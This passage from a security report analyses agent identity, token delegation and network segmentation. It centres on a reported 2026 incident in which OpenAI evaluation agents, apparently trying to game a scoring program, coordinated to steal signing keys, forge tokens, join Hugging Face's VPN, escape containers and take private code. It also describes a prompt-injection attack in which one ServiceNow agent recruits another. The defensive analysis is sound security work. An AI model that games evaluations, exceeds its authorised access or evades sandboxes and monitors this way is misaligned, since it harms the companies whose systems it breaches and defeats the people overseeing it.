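The agents also found a key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens. An intruder with a signing key can issue new tokens that pass every check, instead of having to steal existing ones. An agent used such a forged token to download a private 731 MB CyberGym file. The forgery was possible because a compromised program could read the signing key, and the service that checked the token worked as designed.

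### The VPN key

Hugging Face protected its source code by requiring a login and restricting which network locations could reach it. The company's VPN connects approved machines outside the office to its internal network. One of the stolen secrets was a reusable key for adding machines to the VPN. Hugging Face used the key for automated software tests.

At 22:59 on 12 July, agents used this key to enrol the container at Modal, which then counted as internal to Hugging Face even though it ran on a machine that belonged to neither company. Less than two hours later, agents were downloading source code through the VPN, and they took four private repositories in all. The location check gave no protection because anyone with the key could join the internal network. The login didn't help either, because the agents had found the keys for the code repositories and the VPN within an hour of each other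 among Hugging Face's Kubernetes secrets, so one theft defeated both controls.

Tailscale says the agents used the stolen key to enroll 181 machines and exploited no flaw in its software. The company, which sells its VPN as a zero-trust product, writes that it should have been able to prevent the intrusion anyway. It believes Hugging Face did not need this kind of long-lived key, and recommends having a proxy supply the credentials, as Anthropic does for its hosted agents. Tailscale sells such a proxy, but the incident still supports the recommendation.

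The last important boundary protected the software that Hugging Face ships. On 13 July an agent changed a private code repository and opened a draft request to merge the change. This started an automated test that sent a signal out over the network. The request never led to a merge or a release. ZenML reports that execution policies blocked attempts to exploit the code pipeline, and Hugging Face's review found that its published packages and container images matched the expected versions. The agents could propose changes, but that permission alone did not put their code into production.

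Hugging Face's monitoring detected the intrusion but rated it too low in severity to call the on-call staff, according to ZenML. Most of the attack took place over a weekend. When the security team became involved, it shut down the component the agents had entered through and cut network access. The last recorded action came at 14:14 on 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says severe alerts now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Elastic, a security software company, has since matched each stage of the attack to detection rules.

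The agents read five datasets, whose names and files suggest a connection to the two benchmarks. Hugging Face found no effect on other customer-facing models, datasets or packages. The only customer records the agents read were operational data about searches on its dataset server. The loss was small because of what the agents were looking for, since their administrator rights would have allowed them to do much more.

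### 19 July at OpenAI

While some agents were inside Hugging Face, others attacked Artifactory again. They tried and failed to become administrators on 9 July, but on 13 July they ran code in the service and stole its token-signing key, which let them issue themselves administrator tokens.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company as a customer a day later to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

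On 19 July, agents running another internal model found the stolen signing key and the code for forging tokens in parts of Artifactory's cache that anyone could read. The key still worked six days after the theft, so they did not have to repeat the attack. Some agents used a publicly known Linux flaw to break out of a container, take over its host and spread through the surrounding cluster. According to Willison's reconstruction, they got cloud credentials from the metadata service, as at Hugging Face, and exploited service accounts with more permissions than they needed. They eventually obtained cluster-administrator rights.

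OpenAI's table of events shows how much happened after the first alert:

| Time on 19 July | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A monitoring tool reports unusual activity by accounts associated with Artifactory |
| 14:43 | Agents steal tokens from a compromised worker and use cloud credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors |
| 15:59 | Agents gain root access to a host in the cluster |
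| 16:35 | Agents create a privileged container on the cluster |
| 16:48 | An agent creates a new Artifactory administrator account |
| 17:34 | An agent solves an ExploitGym task by the intended kind of attack |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the active ExploitGym runs |

The shutdown began five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. The alert came before the agents read the secrets and took over the host, so a quick stop could have prevented both. OpenAI says it is building tools that can find and halt evaluations across the company. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and expects them to pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes.

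The agents also created public entry points in OpenAI's cloud, which may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. OpenAI found no effect on customer data or its products.

On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files that agents had stored outside the company. They asked Hugging Face to revoke them and learned that it had already replaced two after an intrusion into its own systems. OpenAI then realized that its agents might be the attackers. It blocked ExploitGym completely and removed Artifactory from the research environment. It also initially denied all outbound access, and has since begun permanently restricting connections out of its research clusters. Responders disabled 311 repositories used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

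The wider shutdown took longer. OpenAI reported that all workloads using the research model's family had stopped by 23 July, and it ended all training and use of the main model on 25 July. Staff found and shut down one more version of a related model on 29 July. OpenAI also paused reinforcement-learning training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

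### How many agents took part, and why

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so most never joined the board. Both GPT-5.6 Sol and the internal research model took part, but OpenAI says the research model drove most of the intrusion.

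All this looked like a single intruder to Hugging Face. Its interactive replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, counts 17,613 actions over five calendar days, including 7,677 on 11 July. Most of the actions achieved nothing, but hundreds of agents could try different routes in parallel, and any agent that found a working credential could share it with the rest. A limit on each agent's attempts would not have covered their combined activity.

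The investigators disagree somewhat about the motive. Hugging Face believes the agents wanted to steal the solutions to the tests, and OpenAI gives a similar explanation. Wijk and colleagues read the agents' reasoning and concluded that most wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the answers, but they wrongly believed the program would also check whether they had obtained them in the intended way. Either motive would make this misalignment, since no outsider directed the agents.

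The METR and Redwood study has clear limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over several visits and worked from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board, with a small fraction of the communication missing. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They did not cover the training incidents in May or the attack on OpenAI's infrastructure on 19 July, and they did not check OpenAI's own report. OpenAI could remove non-public information, though the researchers say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free model access. The counts of 1,200 and 700 are therefore good estimates for one week and one main message board.

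Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyse the logs with commercial models, which refused because the logs contained real attack code. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own machines. Forman and colleagues later recovered more than 80,000 pieces of the agents' code from public links. The code had stayed online for over two months and contained Hugging Face credentials, which the company had already revoked in July.

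### Controls that failed, held or were absent

| Control | Company | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block on direct internet access | OpenAI | Held, but agents bypassed it | Artifactory could reach the internet for them |
| Separation between agents | OpenAI | Failed | All agents could see the same repository |
| Limits on the shared Artifactory credential | OpenAI | Failed | It allowed writing, and a flaw turned it into administrator access |
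| Virtual machine around the sandbox | OpenAI | Failed | Two agents gained root access in it |
| Stopping a run after an alert | OpenAI | Failed in June, slow in July | Staff let the first run continue and took over five hours to stop the second |
| Isolation between cloud customers | Modal | Held | Agents controlled only one customer's container |
| Allowlist of web addresses | Hugging Face | Held for remote addresses | It did not cover files on the worker |
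| Limits on a host's credentials | Hugging Face | Held for one agent | Other agents used different requests and credentials |
| Block on the metadata service | Hugging Face | Absent | Containers could collect their host's credentials |
| Separate credentials for each cluster | Hugging Face | Absent | Several clusters accepted one administrator credential |
| Source code restricted to the internal network | Hugging Face | Failed | A stolen VPN key made an outside machine internal |
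| Checks before code reaches production | Hugging Face | Held | The agents' change never led to a merge or release |

Many of these controls enforced their rules correctly. The outbound block stopped the agent's connection, the allowlist blocked remote addresses, and the VPN admitted only machines with a valid key. The agents succeeded because they had another route to the same destination or held a credential that the rule accepted.

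### A research environment compared with an ordinary company

OpenAI's tests differed from normal office use in ways that made an attack more likely. Agents had to break into software, and some of the tasks were probably impossible. The agents could work for far longer than OpenAI's products allow. The main model was a prototype that OpenAI had trained for persistence and never meant to release. OpenAI had removed the filters that block dangerous cyber work and gave the agents only short, generic instructions.

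OpenAI has since run preliminary experiments on how much the safeguards matter. When the models ran with the instructions and harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. A hundredfold reduction applied to 700 attackers would leave seven. With so few agents to share discoveries, the attack might have stalled, although a single agent with a working credential can still do a lot of damage. OpenAI also found that a second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run that the company checked.

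An ordinary company is also worse off because the invoice agent already has working accounts, which it could misuse on its first step if it went wrong. OpenAI's agents began with little more than a package repository and had to find or steal almost everything else. An outsider who took control of the invoice agent could also supply the persistence and attack skills that its model might lack or refuse to use.

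Hugging Face was running normal production systems, not an experiment. The weaknesses in those systems were long-lived keys, a reachable metadata service and an administrator account shared between clusters, all of which human intruders could also have used. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, quotes the company's conclusion that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". A company that had left such a key in place for years, assuming nobody would find it soon, would have had less than a day to notice the intruder before it gained administrator rights.

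## Agent identity and borrowed authority

The agents that broke into Hugging Face did much of their damage using other programs' credentials, and most of the services they called had no basis for rejecting the requests. An agent doing its ordinary job also uses borrowed authority. Whose authority it borrows determines what it can do and whose name appears in the logs.

### Three ways to give an agent authority

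The quickest way to give an agent access is to reuse another program's service account. Suppose the example company's invoice agent logs in with the accounting software's account, which can change every order and supplier record. The agent can now change a supplier's bank details, which its job never requires. The log records only the account's name, so nobody can tell from it whether the agent or the accounting software made a change. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a similar hypothetical case, in which a purchasing agent on a reused account places orders that break company policy and alters bank details while "fixing" data. Auditors notice after two weeks and have to reconstruct events from chat records, fragments of prompts and tool logs.

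The company could instead let the agent use an accountant's own login. The agent could then do anything she can, including approving payments. As Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026) describes, if a web page tricks the agent into exporting a customer list at 2 a.m., the logs show a legitimate employee running a legitimate export. According to NIST's August 2026 post on agent identity, *Back to the Future*, people now commonly hand their credentials to agents, which undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who carried out a transaction. An employee could also blame the agent for something she did herself.

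NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. The company then decides which of a user's rights the agent may exercise for them. For example, an accountant may be allowed to read orders, open tickets and approve payments, while her agent may only read orders and open tickets.

| Arrangement | What the agent can do | Name in the log | Effect of cutting the agent off |
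|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | Everything the account's other programs need | The account | The other programs stop too |
| User's own credentials | Everything the user can do | The user | The user needs new credentials |
| Separate identity with delegated rights | The part of the user's rights that the company allows | The user and the agent | Only the agent stops |

The invoice agent has its own accounts, so the company can at least tell its actions apart from people's. But those accounts have the same rights regardless of the agent's task or who wrote the text it is reading.

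### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described this weakness in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A company ran a compiler on a machine shared by many customers. The compiler had permission to write to a protected directory that held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. Customers could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and when one gave the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission.

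A confused deputy is a program that holds authority from one party and misuses it at the request of another. The invoice agent can become one without any stolen password. A supplier can't log in to the order database, but it can send an invoice containing a sentence that tells the agent to list other suppliers' prices in the ticket. The agent looks up the prices and opens the ticket under its own account, and the order database and ticket system both allow this because the account has the required permissions. If the ticket system emails a copy of each ticket to the supplier concerned, the supplier receives its competitors' prices.

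Hardy's compiler could go wrong through one input, a file name, which its programmers could have learned to check. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, so it may treat any sentence in an invoice as a request.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies an object and carries the right to use it. A customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and no customer held one for the billing file. For the invoice agent, the equivalent is a token for each invoice that covers only the relevant orders. If the token covers whichever order number appears on the invoice, the supplier still chooses what the agent reads. A safer token covers only orders placed with the supplier whose identity the mail server has confirmed. If the database held 6,000 orders spread evenly over 50 suppliers, a planted instruction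 could then reach 120 orders, and the supplier already knows what is in them.

### Agents that recruit other agents

An agent that can pass work to other agents can misuse their tools as well as its own. The Hacker News (2025) reported in November that AppOmni, a business software security company, had demonstrated this on Now Assist, the AI product of ServiceNow, which makes a widely used ticket system. Now Assist lets an agent that can't finish a task look for another that can. By default, agents that a company deploys to the same chat channel join one team and can discover each other.

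Aaron Costello, who led AppOmni's security research, deployed two ready-made agents to a channel that only an administrator could use. One read and summarised tickets, and the other could read, create and change records. He then created a low-privilege user who could open tickets but not read other people's. As this user, he opened a ticket and wrote instructions in its description for any agent that read it. The agent was to copy the description of a second, forbidden ticket into the user's ticket, and to find other agents if it could not do so alone. When the administrator asked for the user's ticket to be categorised, the first agent recruited the second, which made the copy. Costello then opened the ticket as the user and read the forbidden text. ServiceNow's protection against planted instructions was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator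 role and to send data out by email.

Now Assist agents run by default with the rights of whoever starts the interaction, so both agents had the administrator's rights from the start. The first agent recruited the second only for a tool it lacked. The attacker gained privileges when an administrator's agent read the ticket. ServiceNow confirmed that this behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation.

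Costello's demonstration shows that a company could be exposed under the default settings. It doesn't show how often such an attack would work, because he built the scenario himself and gave no success rate. AppOmni also sells a monitoring product for the problem. Costello recommends grouping agents into small teams by task and requiring a person to approve any tool that changes records or sends email. NIST is more cautious about approvals, because people who receive too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them.

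Both remedies leave the agents with all of the administrator's rights. If the request to categorise a ticket had produced a token valid only for that ticket, the second agent could not have read the forbidden ticket, whatever tools it had. NIST's post mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification under development that would carry authorisation along a chain of people and agents and narrow it at each delegation.

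### From a running program to a limited token

Before a company can delegate rights to an agent, its systems need a reliable way to identify the agent. A workload identity is a cryptographic identity that a company issues to a running program. SPIFFE, an open standard that NIST recommends as a starting point, defines the form of these identities. In SPIRE, a program that implements the standard, an administrator first registers which program should get which name. For example, the administrator might register a certain container image running in the accounts department as the invoice agent. When the harness starts, it requests its identity from a small SPIRE program on the same host, without a password. The SPIRE program uses the operating system to identify the calling process, checks the result against the registration, and returns a private key and a short-lived certificate, which often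 expires within an hour. It replaces both before the certificate expires.

This removes the need to store a first password on the machine. But the check can only distinguish processes that the operating system distinguishes. If code written by the model runs in the same container and under the same user as the harness, it can request the harness's identity and get it.

The harness uses its certificate to prove its identity to the database through mutual TLS. In ordinary TLS, the encryption behind secure websites, only the server proves who it is. In mutual TLS, the harness also sends its certificate and signs part of the opening exchange with its private key. The database checks the signature and that an authority it trusts issued the certificate. The private key never crosses the network, so someone who records the exchange can't use it to impersonate the harness.

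At this point the database can identify the invoice agent but not the person it is acting for. OAuth, a standard for letting one program use another service on someone's behalf, can add this information through token exchange, a method specified in RFC 8693 in January 2020. The harness sends an authorisation server two tokens, one from the accountant who made the request and one identifying the agent. The server checks whether this agent may act for this accountant. If so, it issues a new token with the accountant's name in the "sub" field and the agent's in the "act" field. The token also specifies which service may accept it, what it permits and when it expires. The database can now apply both parties' limits and log both names.

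Token exchange doesn't narrow permissions by itself, because the authorisation server will issue a token as broad as its policy allows. With an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, the harness can ask for permission to read only order 4417, rather than a traditional permission such as "read orders". Longer delegation chains are a weak point, because although a token can list the earlier agents, under RFC 8693 the current agent is the only one services should consider when making decisions. The earlier ones are included only as information. Darinor accordingly describes the delegation chain as something nobody enforces yet. When an agent starts work because an email has arrived, there is also no user for it to act for, so it acts on its own authority. Bradshaw suggests giving such an agent a named sponsor, which at least makes one person answerable for it.

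Expiry limits how long a stolen token is useful. In July 2026, agents posted Hugging Face's production credentials on their message board 26 minutes after obtaining them. By then a five-minute token would have expired, but a one-hour token would still have had 34 minutes left. Short expiry doesn't help if the thief also takes a refresh token, which a program uses to get new access tokens without another login.

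A service can also refuse a token that comes from the wrong program. With Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), the harness creates a key pair and the authorisation server puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token. For each request, the harness signs a short statement containing the address it is calling, the type of request and the time. A thief who copies the token from a log can't produce that signature. Mutual TLS can give the same protection if the token contains a fingerprint of the harness's certificate. Neither method helps against an intruder who can also use the private key.

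Finally, a service may accept a token only from listed network addresses. This is compatible with zero trust because the service uses location only to refuse requests, and a request from a listed address still needs a valid token.

### Keeping secrets out of the agent's container

All these methods depend on a stored key or token. An agent may print anything it can read, or send it to a stranger who words a request in the right way. NIST notes that API keys and tokens are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs, where an agent may also find other people's credentials.

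*Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026), a paper by the developers of an open-source platform for running agents, describes placing the agent in one container and its tools in others, called sidecars. The containers run as one unit and can communicate within it, but their files and processes are separate. If the invoice agent ran this way, only the sidecar that queries the database would receive the database password. The agent would request order 4417 from that sidecar and receive the order. Code that searched the agent's container would not find the password.

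Each Agyn agent also gets its own certificate when it starts. The platform stops an idle agent after five minutes by default and deletes its network identity, so an attacker has little time to use it. A gateway reads the identity from the mutual TLS connection and passes it to every service behind the gateway, so those services can identify the calling agent.

Benkovich and Valkov conclude that even a compromised model cannot leak credentials or reach unauthorised services. They compare the features of several platforms but report no attacks on their own platform, so their conclusion rests on its design. It would fail if, for example, a tool included its password in an error message. A flaw in the shared kernel could also expose the sidecar, so a proxy on another machine, such as the one Anthropic uses for its hosted agents, better isolates the secret from the agent.

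A hijacked agent can still misuse the calls that a sidecar or proxy permits, but only while it is running, whereas an agent that has copied a password can share it with many other agents. NIST warns that the proxy can also be bypassed through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, because it lets a tool ask the user for more information during a task. The tool could ask for a password, although the protocol's rules warn against using this feature for sensitive information.

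### The Salesloft Drift thefts

In August 2025, intruders used stolen tokens from Drift, an AI chat product for sales teams, to take data from hundreds of companies. Salesloft, which sells Drift, kept tokens that connected it to its customers' accounts at other services, including Salesforce, where companies store records about their own customers.

The thefts ran from 8 August to at least 18 August, according to Google's report on the campaign, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The intruders presented the tokens to Salesforce, counted the records in each account and exported them in bulk. They then searched the data for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service, because customers' records often contain these credentials. This is the credential-gathering step of lateral movement,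 except that the next system might belong to another company. On 9 August the intruders also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. CyberScoop reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the first known theft. The intruders needed only the tokens to get in. They exploited no flaw in Salesforce's core platform, and Larsen and colleagues describe no manipulation of Drift's language model.

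Okta, which sells identity software, also used Drift, and intruders tried its token too. Its security chief, David Bradbury, told CyberScoop there was a "short burst of attempts". According to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025), Salesforce refused the token because the connection came from an address that Okta had not authorised. Okta calls this restriction the most important control in preventing the breach.

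Comparing Okta with the more than 700 affected organisations gives weaker evidence for the address rule than an experiment would. Nobody has published how many of those organisations had the same rule, or how many Drift customers escaped for other reasons. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) also credits other controls, including central login, automatic removal of old accounts and restrictions on which client programs may connect. Okta sells security products, so it also has a commercial interest in describing its own success.

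The logs are better evidence than the comparison. Okta reports that the attempt failed at the address check, before the intruders gained any access. Central login and account removal would not have stopped a valid token that one machine presents to another. Google's list of 20 addresses used by the intruders, 18 of them Tor exit nodes and two belonging to cloud providers, is consistent with Okta's account. Drift had declared in advance which addresses it would use, so a customer that accepted its token only from those addresses would very probably have refused all 20.

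The case is therefore fairly good evidence that the address rule stopped one attempt, but it doesn't show how much such rules reduce breaches in general. These intruders had hundreds of easier targets and little reason to persist with Okta. Requests sent through Drift's own servers would have come from an approved address, and the July 2026 agents got past Hugging Face's location check with a stolen VPN key. Okta also reports escaping a similar theft of tokens from Gainsight, another software supplier, in late 2025, but this adds little evidence because Okta doesn't mention any attempt to use its tokens.

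Other companies lacked the rule partly because address restrictions have to be set up by hand, with information from every supplier. Okta says many services don't support them at all. Binding tokens to a key would have worked wherever the thief connected from, but both the supplier and the service have to support it.

### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST has no finished standard for agent identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) outlines a possible project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products. NIST took comments until 2 April on questions such as how to identify, authorise and audit agents, and how to limit the damage from planted instructions (NIST, 2026). *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026),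 the notice for a conference talk on 10 November, reports over 600 formal responses and still describes the demonstration project as planned.

The NCCoE project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, has a summary of the comments and a collection of online resources. The agency now writes "SI", for super intelligence, where it used to write "AI". A draft project description is still to come, but the agency has published posts, including the one from August and a second on 27 October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

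NIST's guidance on tokens in general is further along, with the final version released on 15 September (NIST, 2026). According to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026), it tells federal agencies and cloud providers how to protect tokens when they issue, verify and revoke them. A company deploying agents now can use this guidance along with SPIFFE and OAuth, but has to work out for itself how to combine them for a chain of agents.

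### Valid credentials in the wrong hands

Even a perfect version of this scheme would approve the supplier's request for competitors' prices if the agent's token covered them. Li and colleagues call an agent in this position a "hijacked authorized agent". Stronger authentication helps confirm which agent sent a request, but doesn't show why. A narrow token limits the damage, but the system still needs a separate check of whether a permitted action fits the task.

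The scheme also depends on keeping the keys that sign tokens and certificates secret. Li and colleagues assume in their design that the attacker does not have these keys, but in July 2026 agents stole one at OpenAI and another at Hugging Face and forged tokens with them. Most of the protections above fail once an attacker has a signing key. Short lifetimes don't help against someone who can issue a new token every minute. Binding a token to a key doesn't help either, because the forger can bind it to a key of their own, and the log will contain whatever names the forger chose. An address rule still works, since the service applies it separately from the token. Checking each token against the issuer's own list of tokens also works, though it adds a query to each request.

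Companies can reduce the risk by keeping the signing key in a hardware module that signs on request and never releases the key. An intruder who takes over the service that uses the module can still request signatures, but can't copy the key and keep signing after losing access.

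## Microsegmentation and what an agent can reach

A stolen credential is useful only if the thief can connect to a machine that accepts it. On the example company's flat network, a thief on the invoice agent's machine can try 199 others. Microsegmentation reduces that number with rules that block connections by default and let each workload connect only to the few others it needs.

The invoice agent would need four rules, one for each server it uses. Each rule specifies which side may open the connection. The agent may open a connection to the order database, which may reply but may not open a connection to the agent.

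### Firewalls, subnets and sandboxes

A perimeter firewall never handles the agent's query to the order database, because both machines are inside.

Many companies also divide their internal networks into subnets, ranges of network addresses that exchange traffic with one another only through a router or firewall. CISA's *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025), a planning guide for US federal agencies, calls this coarse division macrosegmentation. A subnet for each department would keep the invoice agent's machine away from a laptop in marketing, but the agent could still reach the other nine machines in accounts, and an accountant may approve payments on one of those.

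A sandbox limits what code can do on its own machine, such as which files it can read, but it may leave the network open, as the virtual machines in UK AISI's July test did. Microsegmentation restricts network access but doesn't protect the agent's own machine, so code written by the model can still read the harness's tokens if the code and the harness share a container.

The guide doesn't mention AI agents, but CISA lists insider threats, bugs and misconfigured systems among the problems that microsegmentation helps to contain.

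### Where the rules run

The same four rules can run in several places, and where they run determines what an agent would have to take over to switch them off.

A host firewall is part of a machine's operating system and filters the traffic entering and leaving that machine. Many host firewalls can identify which program opened a connection, so they could let the harness query the database but block the same query from a script. But anyone with administrator rights on the machine can turn the firewall off. If the invoice agent gained those rights, it could turn off the outbound rules on its own machine, while inbound rules on the other machines would still block it. A company that relies on host firewalls therefore needs rules at both ends. CISA adds that this kind of control needs software on every machine, which some appliances and older systems can't run.

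A hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines on a physical host, can filter each virtual machine's traffic from outside. An agent with full control of its virtual machine therefore can't change the filtering rules unless it also breaks into the hypervisor. OpenAI's outbound block likewise held on 9 July after an agent had gained root access in its virtual machine.

By default, Kubernetes lets every container in a cluster connect to every other. An operator can change this with a network policy, which selects containers by label, such as "invoice-agent", and lists the connections they may open or accept. Networking software on each host enforces the policy. The rules still apply when Kubernetes moves a container to another host, which suits agents that start and stop many times a day. But the containers share the host's kernel, and an agent that takes over the host, as one did at Hugging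 Face, also gets past the rules enforced there.

A service mesh puts a small proxy next to each workload and sends the workload's traffic through it. The proxies check each other's workload identities with mutual TLS, so a rule can name the invoice agent instead of a network address. A rule can also allow only certain requests, so that the agent can read orders but not change them. The database's proxy has to enforce these rules, because code in the agent's container may be able to bypass the agent's proxy. A mesh can't help if that code has also obtained the harness's identity, because the database's proxy can't distinguish its requests from the genuine agent's.

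Routers, firewall appliances and cloud providers' filters can enforce such rules too. CISA expects most organisations to combine several methods. It also advises them to work out how an intruder could bypass each one, so that staff can monitor the routes they can't close.

### Writing rules for an agent

Staff first have to find out which connections each workload needs. The Cloud Security Alliance's *what to expect when starting out with microsegmentation* lists recording the traffic between workloads as the first step. CISA recommends taking one application or environment at a time. Staff record its connections, check the list for gaps, and turn it into rules. They can then run the rules in a permissive mode, which reports violations but blocks nothing, and add any missing connections before they start blocking.

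Writing rules from recorded traffic suits a payroll system, which does much the same thing every month, but it goes wrong more easily with agents. Suppose the invoice agent fetches a library from the mirror on about one day in a hundred. If staff record its traffic for 30 days, the chance that they never see a fetch is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. Their rules would then block the agent the next time it needed a library.

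A recording can also include connections that the agent made but its job didn't require. If OpenAI had derived rules from its agents' traffic in late May, those rules would have permitted the message board. A person therefore has to compare the recorded connections with the task.

Many agents have no fixed task, which is the larger difficulty. A coding agent at the example company might handle 50 kinds of job, each of which needs the mirror and three machines that no other job needs. The agent would never need more than 4 machines at once, but a permanent set of rules would have to permit 50 × 3 + 1 = 151, about three quarters of the network.

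Rules that change with the task would keep the number at 4. CISA describes advanced microsegments whose boundaries can shift from moment to moment with access needs. For the coding agent, the company's scheduling system could open four connections when a job starts and close them when it ends. The list of connections must not come from the agent, because a compromised agent would request whatever its attacker wanted. It could come from the person who assigns the job or from a fixed menu of job types.

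The company would also have to replace the agent's container between jobs. Otherwise, an intruder who stayed in the same container could collect credentials from four machines at a time and reach all 151 by the end of the fiftieth job.

CISA acknowledges that small segments are hard to develop, deploy and maintain. It says larger ones are easier to manage but may need more monitoring, because an intruder can reach more within them.

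### The network as a graph

An agent may be able to harm many fewer or many more machines than it can connect to. It may lack a password for some of them, but every machine it captures has connections of its own.

A directed graph, which is a set of points joined by arrows, captures both effects. Each point is a machine. An arrow runs from machine A to machine B if both of these conditions hold:

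1. The network permits a connection between A and B.
2. Someone who controls A can use that connection to take over or misuse B, either with a credential that B accepts or through a flaw.

The agent's blast radius is the set of machines it can reach by following arrows from its own machine, over any number of steps.

An agent needs both a network connection to a system and a credential that the system accepts, so removing either one closes that path. At Hugging Face, the stolen key for the code repositories became useful only after the VPN key provided a network connection.

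To calculate the blast radius at the example company, we assume the worst case for the second condition, in which an intruder can use every permitted connection in the direction the rules let a machine open it. We also assume that the agent's four servers belong to the IT department and open no connections outside it.

On the flat network, arrows run from the agent's machine to all the others, so the blast radius is 199.

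Now suppose the company gives each department its own subnet. Machines can connect freely within their department, and everyone can connect to the four servers. The agent can connect to 9 machines in accounts and the 4 servers, 13 in total. But it can go on from a captured server to the other 6 machines in the IT department, so the blast radius is 19.

With a separate set of rules for each workload, the agent can connect only to its 4 servers. The ticket system may also connect to the mail server to send email, but the agent can already reach that server, so the blast radius is 4 servers.

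That last figure holds only while the agent can't change what the mirror serves. The mirror opens no connections to other departments, but every machine in the company downloads software from it and runs that software. The rules wouldn't block a tampered package, because it would travel back along a connection that the downloading machine had opened. Once an agent takes over the mirror, arrows run from it to every other machine.

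| Network | Permitted connections in the whole company | Machines the agent can connect to | Blast radius | Blast radius after the agent takes over the mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 39,800 | 199 | 199 | 199 |
| Split by department | 2,560 | 13 | 19 | 199 |
| Restricted per workload | 800, if each machine needs four others on average | 4 | 4 | 199 |

OpenAI's agents tried this step in July with their substitute container image. Connection rules can't remove the attack paths out of the mirror, because the machines need the mirror to do their work. Checking each package's publisher signature can close those paths, provided the mirror doesn't hold the publisher's signing key.

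One badly placed rule can do as much damage as the mirror. Suppose the order database is allowed to connect to a backup server, and the backup server is allowed to log in to every machine to copy its files. Each permission has a good reason, but together they raise the agent's blast radius from 4 to 199. Reviewers would miss this if they checked rules one at a time, so they have to trace the chains of connections that the rules allow.

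The worst case also overstates how far an intruder would get, since most permitted connections don't come with a stolen password or an exploitable flaw. Suppose only 2% do, at random. On the flat network, each captured machine would then lead to about four more (199 × 0.02), and the intruder would probably capture nearly every machine in the company. With four permitted connections per machine, each captured machine would lead to only 0.08 more on average, and most intrusions would never spread beyond the first machine.

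An intrusion can keep growing only if each captured machine leads, on average, to the capture of more than one new machine; otherwise it dies out. A company can therefore stop most spread without finding every weak password, as long as it permits few enough connections. Stopping spread is harder in real networks than this calculation suggests, because usable connections tend to cluster. One administrator credential that works everywhere, like the one that several of Hugging Face's clusters accepted, makes many connections usable at once.

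### Three barriers in a row

Segmentation often makes an intruder pass several barriers in a row. Suppose three barriers separate the invoice agent from the company's payment system, and the agent gets past any one of them once in 100 tries. If every attempt starts afresh, the agent would pass all three about once in a million attempts on average (1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100).

If the agent keeps what it gains, however, it needs about 100 tries for each barrier, or 300 in total. A password found behind the first barrier still works the next day, so the agent can start at the second.

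When agents share what they find, one agent's success helps the rest. If 700 agents, about as many as attacked Hugging Face, each tried the first barrier once with a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one got through would be 1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or 99.9%. That agent could post its password, and all 700 could then start on the second barrier. Three rounds would nearly always be enough to get past three barriers.

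A company can undo this progress by revoking credentials and rebuilding machines from clean copies. If it did both after every 50 tries, the intruder would have to pass all three barriers within one batch of 50. That happens in about 1.4% of batches, so success would take about 3,600 tries on average instead of 300. Resetting after every 10 tries would raise the average to about 88,000.

A company can't count an intruder's tries, so in practice it has to reset on a schedule or after an alert. Short-lived tokens and single-task containers do some of this resetting automatically. A daily reset would still do little against hundreds of agents working in parallel, which could make 50 tries within minutes.

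The reset also has to undo all of the agent's progress. OpenAI's stolen signing key, for example, still worked six days later. Knowledge is harder to revoke than a key. If a company rebuilds a machine with the same flawed software, an agent that remembers the flaw will get in again on its first try.

Finally, the calculation assumes that the barriers fail independently. If one administrator password opens all three, they amount to a single barrier, and the agent needs only about 100 tries.

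### Agents on simulated company networks

The figure of one success in 100 tries is invented. Researchers measure agents' actual performance on cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks.

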